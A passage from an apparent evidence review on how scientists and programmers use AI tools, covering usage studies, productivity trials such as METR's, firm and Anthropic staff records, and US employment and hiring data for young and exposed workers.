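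Low use has different causes for data gathering and idea development. Much data gathering is physical, so a chatbot can't do it. Developing an idea takes little typing and often happens during other work, so a classifier that gives each session one label can miss it. Anthropic also suggests that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas, or think current AI is not good at generating them.

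OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* reports that 68% of the scientists it studied had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. This is compatible with Anthropic's much lower figure of 4.2%, because OpenAI counted people and Anthropic counted sessions. If every scientist had 50 sessions and used two of them to develop ideas, the share would be 100% of scientists but 4% of sessions.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), the full paper behind that figure, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Scientists exploring a direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, it was usually their own, and they asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. AI therefore has some influence on which questions scientists choose, but the records can't show whether its suggestions were good.

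In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes working with Claude to build a set of tools for exact calculations. Claude then found uses for the tools in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct, but at first they were of little interest to scientists. Schwartz had to work with experts in each field to find questions that people there cared about.

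Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages in the ChatGPT study, whereas data analysis was the largest category in both of Anthropic's samples. The difference may come from the products and their customers, as it does for programming. *How do researchers actually use AI-powered science tools?* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, examined an earlier set of 258,935 queries from 2025 and found that requests for a literature report averaged 37 words, against about five for an ordinary academic search. Users skipped the introduction of these reports 43% of the time and often returned to them days later. They were using AI to find and condense papers, but many still chose for themselves what to read closely.

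Scientists who tried Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, found it weaker at judging evidence, and told the magazine The Scientist that it needed a better approach to questioning data. Researchers reviewing literature weigh the quality of each paper as well as counting how many support a claim, and one of the scientists could get the AI to do this only to some extent. Scientists using ChatGPT also did much of the judging themselves. Liao and colleagues found that they asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise.

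Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that 73.3% of biology and biomedicine sessions in Claude Science had a high degree of AI autonomy, compared with 23.7% in ordinary Claude. Part of this gap may exist because people who choose a specialised tool bring it different tasks. As with Claude Code and ordinary office work, the level of delegation reflects the tool as well as the field.

Anthropic used a model of research to estimate how much these differences might matter. If scientists adopted current AI widely, output would roughly double in computer science and statistics and rise by 41% in chemistry. If AI took over everything except physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, where physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time. These are scenarios, not forecasts. The laboratory figure is higher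 than time savings alone would produce, because a researcher who spent no time on the other 60% could finish only 2.5 times as many projects. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the model's other assumptions, such as how a laboratory would spend the money it saved.

### Social scientists and coding agents

Social science involves little laboratory work and a great deal of data analysis, so coding agents should be useful there. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using one that often was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 4% among education researchers.

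Writing code for data analysis was the most common use of AI. Among people who used coding agents, 97% did this, as did 77% of other AI users. The people who did this made up about two thirds of everyone surveyed. Only a third of AI users had used it to draft prose.

In the six months before the survey, people who used coding agents posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, and started about 10% more projects. They did not submit more papers to journals. The agents may have helped with the early stages of a project, or productive researchers may have been the first to try them. Anthropic is running a randomised experiment that could separate the two explanations.

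The 20% is probably too high for social scientists in general, because it comes from people who volunteered for an Anthropic study that offered free access to Claude. *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?* (Yang, 2026) didn't depend on volunteers. It looked at 15,933 scientists with active accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found signs of Claude Code in the work of 331, or 2.1%. That figure understates the use of coding agents overall, because it misses private projects and other companies' products. Both counts are from early 2026, and Yang expected the share using Claude Code to reach about 10% by the end of the year.

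Mathematicians were among the least likely to use Claude Code in Yang's data, at about 1.4%, yet within the same year AI was solving hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Records from coding tools can therefore miss a field in which AI is very capable.

### How much of this is about coding

Most of the evidence for AI research is about coding. RE-Bench consists of programming problems that contain an experiment, and AI researchers stand out most in the records of a coding agent. Coding is also the main use in the survey of quantitative social scientists. If AI is ahead in these fields because it writes code well, treating their lead as separate from software's largely counts the same lead twice.

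In the rest of science the evidence is more mixed. Data analysis made up about 39% of all sessions in Anthropic's study, and much of it probably involved code. But 11% of research sessions in Claude Code went to drafting manuscripts, so some work done in coding tools isn't coding. Mathematics is the clearest example of research that isn't mainly coding, because the main achievement is an argument rather than a program. It is also the field with the strongest evidence that AI can do the central step of research.

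Coding is a modest part of most researchers' jobs. SciNet estimates that researchers spend 63.4% of their time on duties such as teaching and reviewing papers. Data analysis takes up 27.6% of the remaining time, so an AI that did all of it would cover about a tenth of the average researcher's working time.

The evidence also leaves out large parts of research. Liao and colleagues covered seven fields of natural science, mathematics and engineering, but not medicine, the social sciences or the humanities. Medicine and chemistry had fewer Claude sessions than expected for their numbers of researchers, and researchers in most of the humanities and social sciences made little use of Claude Code. Research inside companies, such as drug development, is probably mostly missing, because the ChatGPT study covers academics and the Claude study covers individuals' accounts.

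Conversation records don't cover specialised AI models, which are built for purposes such as predicting protein structures or forecasting the weather. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 of these models, and the scientists they surveyed used them about as much as coding assistants. A biologist who relies on one every day but never opens a chatbot would not appear in the records of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

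## Experiments and company records on how much work gets done

Test scores and usage records don't measure how much more work people finish with AI. To measure that, researchers have allowed AI for some workers or tasks but not others, and have followed companies before and after they adopted it. Coding agents now clearly help programmers produce more code, but the gain in finished software is much smaller. Trials have not found consistently larger gains in software than in customer support, writing, consulting or law.

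### Trials of early coding assistants

GitHub Copilot, the first widely used AI tool for programmers, initially suggested the next few lines of code as a person typed. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) had 95 programmers write a small web server and gave a random group Copilot. That group took 56% less time than the others. Most of the authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The programmers also all did the same short exercise from scratch, which suits a tool that completes familiar code.

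The gain was smaller in ordinary jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who used Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before they are added). The estimate was imprecise, so the true effect could have been much smaller or larger.

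Later research found the same contrast between exercises and real projects. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025, six of them on Copilot. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could compare studies of completion time with studies of code output. The average effect was 0.33 overall. It was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory effect was statistically significant.

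Only three of the studies took place in companies, so those three could easily have missed a useful gain. But the difference between settings makes sense, because laboratory tasks are short and self-contained, whereas a company's programmers have to understand old code, agree on changes with colleagues and check that nothing else breaks.

Maier and colleagues also found that the average effect did not grow as models improved. They suggest that model ability may not be the main limit on the gains. Alternatively, later studies may have used harder and more realistic work, which would hide an improvement in the tools. Nearly all of this evidence predates the widespread use of coding agents.

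### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR ran a more realistic trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

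The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools and developers working on code they already knew well, so it doesn't show how today's agents affect speed. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is more relevant now, because many claims about AI and productivity still rely on people's own estimates of how much time it saves them.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

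By then, many developers were unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another never finished any of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

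A trial understates AI's benefit when developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each with or without AI, and two take 20 hours each without it but only two hours each with it. AI reduces the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the trial will find no saving. The same bias arises on a larger scale when the developers who gain most from AI don't take part.

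METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to report how long each task had taken. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the data suggest newer models speed up work materially, but that this kind of trial is no longer reliable.

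It is unclear how large the missing part might be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data using assumptions chosen to favour large gains and arrived at a speedup of about 20%, which it did not present as a best guess. The adjustment relied on the largest gains among developers who stayed in the trial, so it can't rule out that some who refused would have gained far more.

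The refusals are some evidence that AI makes programmers much faster, since people rarely turn down paid work to keep a useless tool, but they don't prove it. The developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down, and someone may prefer using an agent because it makes the work less tedious.

### How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Company records avoid the problem of refusals, because nobody has to give up AI for a study. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They include code changes, progress on assigned work, meetings, and use of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

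The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use later adopters as a comparison group for earlier ones. Suppose one firm introduces a coding agent in June and a similar firm waits until January. If pull requests rise by 30% at the first firm and 7% at the second between June and January, the researchers would attribute the difference of 23 percentage points to the agent. They combined many such comparisons, a method called a staggered difference-in-differences design.

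The method works only if the firms would have grown similarly without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long each firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and small pilots, which should have little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, but a firm that is trying to grow quickly might also rush its approvals, and its growth would then look like an effect of AI.

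They looked separately at coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and at agents:

| Outcome | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% (not significant) | 30% |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | 9% | 20% |
| Pull requests | 5% (not significant) | 23% |
| Completed issues and projects | Small, not significant | Small, not significant; an increase above 12% is unlikely |

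An issue is a piece of assigned work, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and it counts as complete once the new code is in use. If agents increased the number of pull requests by 23% and the number of completed issues by at most 12%, then at most about half of the gain in code reached users, and the best estimate is a smaller share.

Chen and Stratton checked whether engineers had used the extra capacity to take on bigger issues, a benefit that a simple count of issues would not show. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer and found no sign that the predicted times had increased.

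Code review was a bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This was partly because the same people had more code to read. The increase in revisions suggests that the code also needed more work, either because it was worse or because engineers understood less of what they were submitting.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment, although their estimate for engineers was too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Their figures also average over everyone at a firm that adopted AI, including engineers who didn't use the tools, so the effect on those who did is probably larger.

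However, a study of individual users found a similar gain. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, as the company introduced Claude Code and a version of Copilot that works as an agent. Engineers who adopted these tools merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted throughout the four-month study. Savelieva cautions that the number of merged pull requests doesn't measure the value they deliver.

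Estimates from GitHub are much higher. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers there. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

These gains were also smaller in released software. *AI boosts worker productivity*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Eastwood, reports that the 180% increase in coding activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. The researchers attribute the gap to the steps that humans still do, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that extra AI work is a poor substitute for scarce human effort. The size of the gain depends heavily on what researchers count. For the middle generation of tools, Quartz reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more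 code submitted for review and 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app stores but no increase in total use. Eastwood reports that many of the new apps seem to have few or no users. But total downloads can stay flat even when apps improve, because people have limited time for apps and a better one mostly takes users from its rivals. Downloads also wouldn't reflect the value of a small tool that saves one accounting department a day a month.

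Some teams now use AI for much of the review as well. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and nobody on the team has a complete picture of the program. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, which people could not have done alone. If this works elsewhere, the gap between code and finished software could narrow quickly. AI review could also miss mistakes that a person with a complete picture would have caught.

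### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic is an obvious place to look for large effects, because its staff make the tools and use them heavily. Its first study, in 2025, surveyed 132 of its engineers, who reported a 50% gain in productivity, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher. METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust such self-reported gains. A newer study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published in October, relied mainly on company records, supplemented by a staff survey and 17 interviews.

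By August, the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working six hours for every hour of human work. In research departments the ratio was 19 to one, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). The higher ratio suggests that AI researchers delegate even more than Anthropic's other staff do. It may also be higher because an agent can run for hours during an experiment while doing very little.

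These ratios measure running time, not work done. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that Anthropic compared agents' running time, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes, with an assumed 40-hour week for each employee. When an agent delegates to other agents, their hours count too, according to Park's summary for Korean developers. If ten agents each spend six minutes on a problem, the total is one agent hour, even if nine find nothing useful. But an agent hour can also contain more work than a human hour, because agents write code much faster than people.

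*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waiting for a person took up 80% of the time in Claude sessions. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Anthropic never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle agents would be a loss only if the extra work they could do were worth having, just as an office printer that is idle most of the day is not a reason to print more.

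The volume of agents' output is stronger evidence of a bottleneck. At 250 words a minute, someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours to read everything their agents produce in a week, which has only 168 hours. Hochstein puts the equivalent at 43 hours in finance and accounting, 26 in legal and policy work, and 12 in marketing and communications. Much of this output is code and intermediate steps that nobody needs to read in full.

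Managing agents is becoming a larger part of the job. The share of sessions spent on tasks such as writing instructions for agents, or having one agent check another, rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Time in meetings also rose 20% for the median employee. Company growth explains some of that, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical staff who don't manage people.

Output per person rose too. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits as in December 2025, and output also rose in every other occupation for which Anthropic reported a count. But Anthropic was growing very fast, so its staff might have closed more sales and processed more contracts even without better tools.

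Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents with 74 who had not, to separate the effect of AI from that of growth. Park reports that an engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Dominguez reports that output rose sharply after adoption.

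This is better evidence than the fivefold rise alone, but the study was not an experiment. Engineers chose when to start using agents, and some may have started because they were about to begin a large project that needed a lot of new code. In that case, the project could have caused many of the extra commits that seem to be an effect of the agent. Wilmers and colleagues warn that adoption is not random and that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code.

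They also compared code that agents wrote with code that the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the program. Engineers deleted or reverted both at about the same rate. This suggests that the agents' code did not have more obvious faults, but it is weaker evidence about faults that take longer than the study's 90 days to appear. Engineers may also have kept the hardest code for themselves.

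### Fewer junior hires

Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Outside technical departments, juniors remained about a quarter of hires. This difference suggests that the change was specific to technical work rather than a general shift in Anthropic's attitude to junior employees.

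A fall in juniors' share of technical hires doesn't necessarily mean that fewer juniors were hired. Anthropic tripled in size in a year, and its technical hiring kept growing. If it had hired 100 technical staff in the earlier period and 300 in the later one, it would have hired 27 juniors both times, and the whole increase would have been in experienced staff.

Managers' survey answers suggest that AI did reduce demand. In an April survey reported in Token Runner, about one in three managers of machine-learning teams and about one in five managers of software engineers said AI had led them to cut back on hiring. Hochstein argues that junior engineers mostly do well-defined tasks, which agents can now do, while the company still needs senior engineers for their judgement and ability to work alone. Apart from AI, a fast-growing company also has reason to prefer experienced people, since they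 need less training.

Anthropic has since looked beyond its own staff in its November report *Working with AI*, which shares its title with the Microsoft study described earlier and draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. They also said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. Such reorganisation takes time, which could explain why studies of the first months after adoption find modest gains.

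### Anthropic's interest and its unusual workforce

Anthropic sells Claude, the product whose effects it is measuring, so a report that Claude can do the work of junior engineers is an advertisement to employers as well as a warning to graduates. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing because Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market.

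This is a reason for caution about the study's emphasis more than its figures. The study includes details awkward for Anthropic, such as agents that spend most of a session waiting and staff who can't read what their agents write. But Park notes that Anthropic published only totals and charts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis or try another definition of an agent hour.

It is harder to tell how far the results apply elsewhere. Anthropic's staff build AI systems, and one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. Many staff know how the models fail and can ask the people who made them. An engineer at a hospital or a bank has neither advantage, and may also face rules about who can approve a change.

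The companies in Chen and Stratton's data are probably a better guide to ordinary software work. Their gain in commits was about 20%, far below Anthropic's fivefold increase. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 20% is an estimate of AI's effect averaged over whole firms, while the fivefold increase is a total change that includes everything else that happened at Anthropic. Even so, the gap suggests that most software companies were far behind Anthropic in early 2026.

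At Anthropic, the automation of software work may also be spreading beyond engineers. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that non-technical employees' use of AI for coding rose from twice a month per person in August 2025 to 90 times a month in May 2026. One salesperson built a business dashboard in three to four hours that would previously have taken engineers several days. Counts of engineers' output don't include software built by other staff.

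### Trials in other occupations

Well-known studies of other occupations mostly used models from 2023 or earlier. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks such as press releases and short reports. Those with access to ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks the researchers picked to suit GPT-4, consultants who used it worked 25% faster, completed 12% more tasks and produced better results than those who didn't. On a task chosen to be beyond the model's ability, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

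In law, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) gave students six realistic assignments. An OpenAI reasoning model raised productivity by 34% to 140% on the assignments where it made a significant difference.

Some of the best evidence from ordinary working conditions comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed more than 5,000 support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more customer problems per hour on average. The gains were largest for newer and less skilled workers and small for the most experienced.

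Programming shows large gains in these comparisons, but not clearly larger than those in other occupations. Programmers in the first Copilot trial took 56% less time, which means they finished about 2.3 times as much work per hour. People doing writing tasks took 40% less time, or finished about 1.7 times as much per hour, and the quality of their work also improved. The best results in law were similar to those in the Copilot trial. In real jobs, the 26% gain in pull requests was larger than the 15% gain in customer support, but experienced developers in METR's first trial were slower when they used AI.

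The comparison is also out of date. Since 2023, researchers have measured the effects of agents on software work several times, while the best-known trials in other occupations are still those that tested chatbots. Most participants in those trials had little experience with AI and were willing to work without it. A recent software trial will understate the gain if it loses the keenest AI users because they won't work without it, and comparing it with an older writing trial will then make the gain in programming look too small.

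### Why commits, tickets and documents don't compare

Anthropic's records cover several occupations at one company over the same months, which removes some of these problems. Dominguez gives the increases in output per person since December 2025. Each could have causes other than better tools:

| Staff | Unit | Output compared with December 2025 | What else could raise the count |
|---|---|---|---|
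| Engineers | Commits | 5.1 times | Splitting work into smaller changes |
| Data scientists | Database queries | 3.1 times | Agents that try many queries to answer one question |
| Legal staff | Contracts | 3.1 times | More customers who accept standard terms |
| Salespeople | Deals | 1.7 times | Stronger demand for Claude |
| Recruiters | Hires | 1.4 times | Higher hiring targets |

Engineers rank first, but AI didn't necessarily help them three times as much as it helped salespeople. Dominguez trusts the commit figure least. A commit is any saved change, whether it corrects one word or adds a whole feature. If an engineer used to save a feature as one large commit and an agent now saves it as five smaller ones, commits rise fivefold while the number of features stays the same.

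A deal can't be split up this way, because a customer has to agree to it. The number of deals also depends on how many customers want to buy, and the number of hires depends on how many people the company decides to employ. AI could halve the time a recruiter spends on each hire without increasing the number of hires.

The units also come from different stages of the work. A commit comes before review, testing and release, while a resolved support ticket is close to what the customer wants. Chen and Stratton's completed issues are closer to a support ticket, and on that measure agents probably added less than 12%, compared with 15% more resolved problems in customer support. Issues and tickets can still take very different amounts of work, as with a fix to a payment system and an answer about a lost password.

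The number of documents is a worse measure of output than either, since AI can make a report longer with almost no effort and leave the reader with more work. A lawyer who produces twice as many pages may have helped the client less. Noy and Zhang had people grade the writing as well as measuring how long it took, but a grade for a press release can't be compared with a count of commits.

A fair comparison would take a random sample of ordinary work from each occupation and measure how long people need, with and without AI, to produce a result the client accepts. It would have to include the time spent on review and corrections, and pay participants enough that they would do their share of the work without AI. METR's experience suggests that getting people to work without AI would be hardest with programmers.

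## Employment and hiring of programmers compared with other workers

Employment data are the best evidence on whether AI is replacing workers across the economy rather than at a single company. They suggest that US employers have hired fewer young people for jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, including programming. But the number of people who write code for a living was still growing in early 2026, and hiring of young people also slowed in such jobs outside computing.

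### Other reasons for the fall in programmer hiring

US job postings for software developers peaked on February 28, 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pallás (2026), in *Good Night, and Good Luck*, analysed figures from the job site Indeed and found that 53% of the total fall in postings came before ChatGPT's release.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also began raising interest rates in March of that year and took them from almost zero to more than 5% in about a year and a half. Companies pay for a software project before it earns money, so higher rates make them less willing to start one. The pandemic hiring boom also ended that year. At its peak, employers were advertising 2.3 times as many software jobs as in early 2020, so part of the fall was a return to normal.

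The third change was a US tax rule that, from 2022, made companies spread the deduction for software development, including developers' pay, over several years. A company that earned $1 million from software and spent it all on developers would previously have owed no tax. If it could deduct only a fifth of their pay in the first year, it would owe tax on $800,000 despite making no profit. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025. Pallás found no serious study of how much the rule affected hiring.

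Software postings have since partly recovered, rising 28% between May 2025 and October 2026 while postings for all jobs stayed flat. Coding agents improved rapidly over the same period, which is evidence against the idea that better agents soon reduce demand for programmers. But the recovery doesn't show that agents increased demand, because the tax rule ended at about the same time and postings had fallen very low. In July 2026, software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

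Postings also change more than employment does. They fell by around 70% from their peak, but employment in computer systems design, an industry that includes many software contractors, fell 5%, from 2.48 million in March 2023 to 2.36 million in September 2026. Companies evidently cut hiring far more than staff. Postings don't measure hiring precisely either, because a company may fill several jobs from one advertisement or advertise a job it never fills.

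### Coders compared with other staff in their industries

Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, tried in *AI and Coder Employment* to separate changes specific to coders from changes in the industries that employ them. They defined coders by skill rather than job title, including occupations for which O*NET rated the importance of programming above about 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. O*NET had no rating for software developers, and its task list suggested that they did little coding, but Crane and Soto included them because developers' own descriptions of their duties involve a lot of it. The whole group made up 3.7% of US employment.

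According to a monthly household survey, growth in coder employment slowed from about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release to about 1% a year afterwards.

Some of the slowdown could have come from weak job growth in the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto therefore estimated how coder employment would have grown if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. Suppose 60% of coders work for software companies and 40% for banks. If other employment grows by 10% at software companies and 5% at banks, coder employment should grow by 8% (60% of 10 plus 40% of 5). If it grows by only 5%, the three-point shortfall is specific to coders.

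After this adjustment, coder employment growth was about 3.2 percentage points a year lower after ChatGPT's release than before. Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than might otherwise have existed. Many potential coders would have found other jobs, so this figure doesn't measure unemployment. In most versions of the analysis, the jobs least exposed to AI showed no similar slowdown, which makes a general economic cause less likely.

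The adjustment removes only influences that affect everyone in an industry equally. A bank that responded to higher interest rates by cancelling new software and keeping its branch staff would employ a smaller share of coders even without AI. The tax change could have had the same effect. Crane and Soto found a similar slowdown in industries with relatively few coders, where they thought the tax change might matter less, but this doesn't rule out interest rates as a cause.

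The timing is ambiguous too. Coders fell behind their industries mostly from mid-2024, which fits AI better than a rise in interest rates two years earlier. But a statistical test found a sudden change in June 2022, before ChatGPT, and coders had already been falling behind by about 1% a year. The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, roughly half of their results lost statistical significance, although nearly all still pointed to a slowdown.

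They also point out that employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to replace coders, even though it had not yet saved them any work. In that case, AI would have caused the slowdown, but the size of the slowdown would not show how much coding AI had taken over.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The household survey is too small to follow narrow age groups reliably, but payroll records are large enough. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It ranks occupations by GPT-4's version of the β exposure ratings and divides them into five groups.

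Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed jobs 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a shortfall of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by 4%.

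In the November 2025 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% relative decline. They adjusted that estimate for changes at individual firms, so the difference between 16% and 19% does not measure how fast the gap was growing.

The gap came from less hiring, and young workers in the most exposed jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. The gap was larger in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks, with no similar pattern where they mostly use it for help. This points towards AI as the cause, because there is no obvious reason interest rates would affect those two kinds of occupation differently.

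Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Adjustment | Growth in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
| Working from home | 15 points lower |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points lower |
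| All three | 8 points lower (not significant) |

The interest-rate result is only partly reassuring because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from periods before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It may not capture how higher rates affected software and other office work.

Adjusting for education changes the results the most. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn through formal education, so adjusting for degrees may also remove part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the results with and without this adjustment as a range.

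The pandemic explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 percentage points above its earlier level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that rise, and the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

Researchers still disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that the link became much weaker once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as the payroll data allowed and still found a link, so the disagreement may come from differences in the data.

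A bigger concern is that the payroll sample may not represent the country, because it includes too many large firms and people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points, and the confidence interval included zero. The national effect could therefore be much smaller than 19%, at least up to 2024.

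Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory compared unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and among workers whose jobs had none. They found no clear difference in how the two groups' unemployment rates had changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected mass job losses but could have missed a smaller rise in unemployment.

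Anthropic found some evidence of slower hiring among young workers. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started new jobs in occupations exposed to AI averaged 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. The drop was barely statistically significant, and there was no such drop among older workers. TechInformed reports that Anthropic later corrected the chart of this result because the labels for exposed and unexposed jobs were swapped.

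Slower hiring doesn't necessarily increase measured unemployment, because some young people may stay in another job or return to education. A graduate who has never had a job also has no previous occupation to report, so the survey can't count them as an unemployed programmer.

### Programmers and other exposed workers

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out every computer occupation, their estimate of the fall in young people's employment hardly changed, so the fall is not confined to programming. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. These findings make it harder to blame the slowdown on the end of the software boom, but also weaken the case that AI is replacing programmers first.

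Clerical workers may have less protection than programmers. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to people aged 26 to 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less than it protects graduates. A receptionist may have fewer options than an experienced programmer, who can move from writing code to directing agents.

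Young developers seem to have done worse than young workers in exposed jobs generally. Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, which Pallás cites, reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown. Employment of young workers across all highly exposed jobs fell 11%, over a longer period. But software had an unusually large hiring boom, so employment of young developers had more room to fall.

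Comparing programmers with other individual occupations is harder. Anthropic's study puts customer service representatives and data entry workers in the same highly exposed group as programmers, so a result for the group can't show which of them lost opportunities first. Translators are also highly exposed, but many are freelancers, so payroll records of full-time employees leave them out. Fewer commissions could cut their income without reducing the number of people who call themselves translators.

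The data on scientists are weaker still. Physicists and some other physical scientists make up about 8% of Crane and Soto's coders, too few to affect the overall result much, so a fall in their employment could easily go unnoticed. A survey of 60,000 workers would include only about 14 computer and information research scientists, and if three of them changed jobs, the count would move by more than 20%.

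### Few layoffs but less hiring

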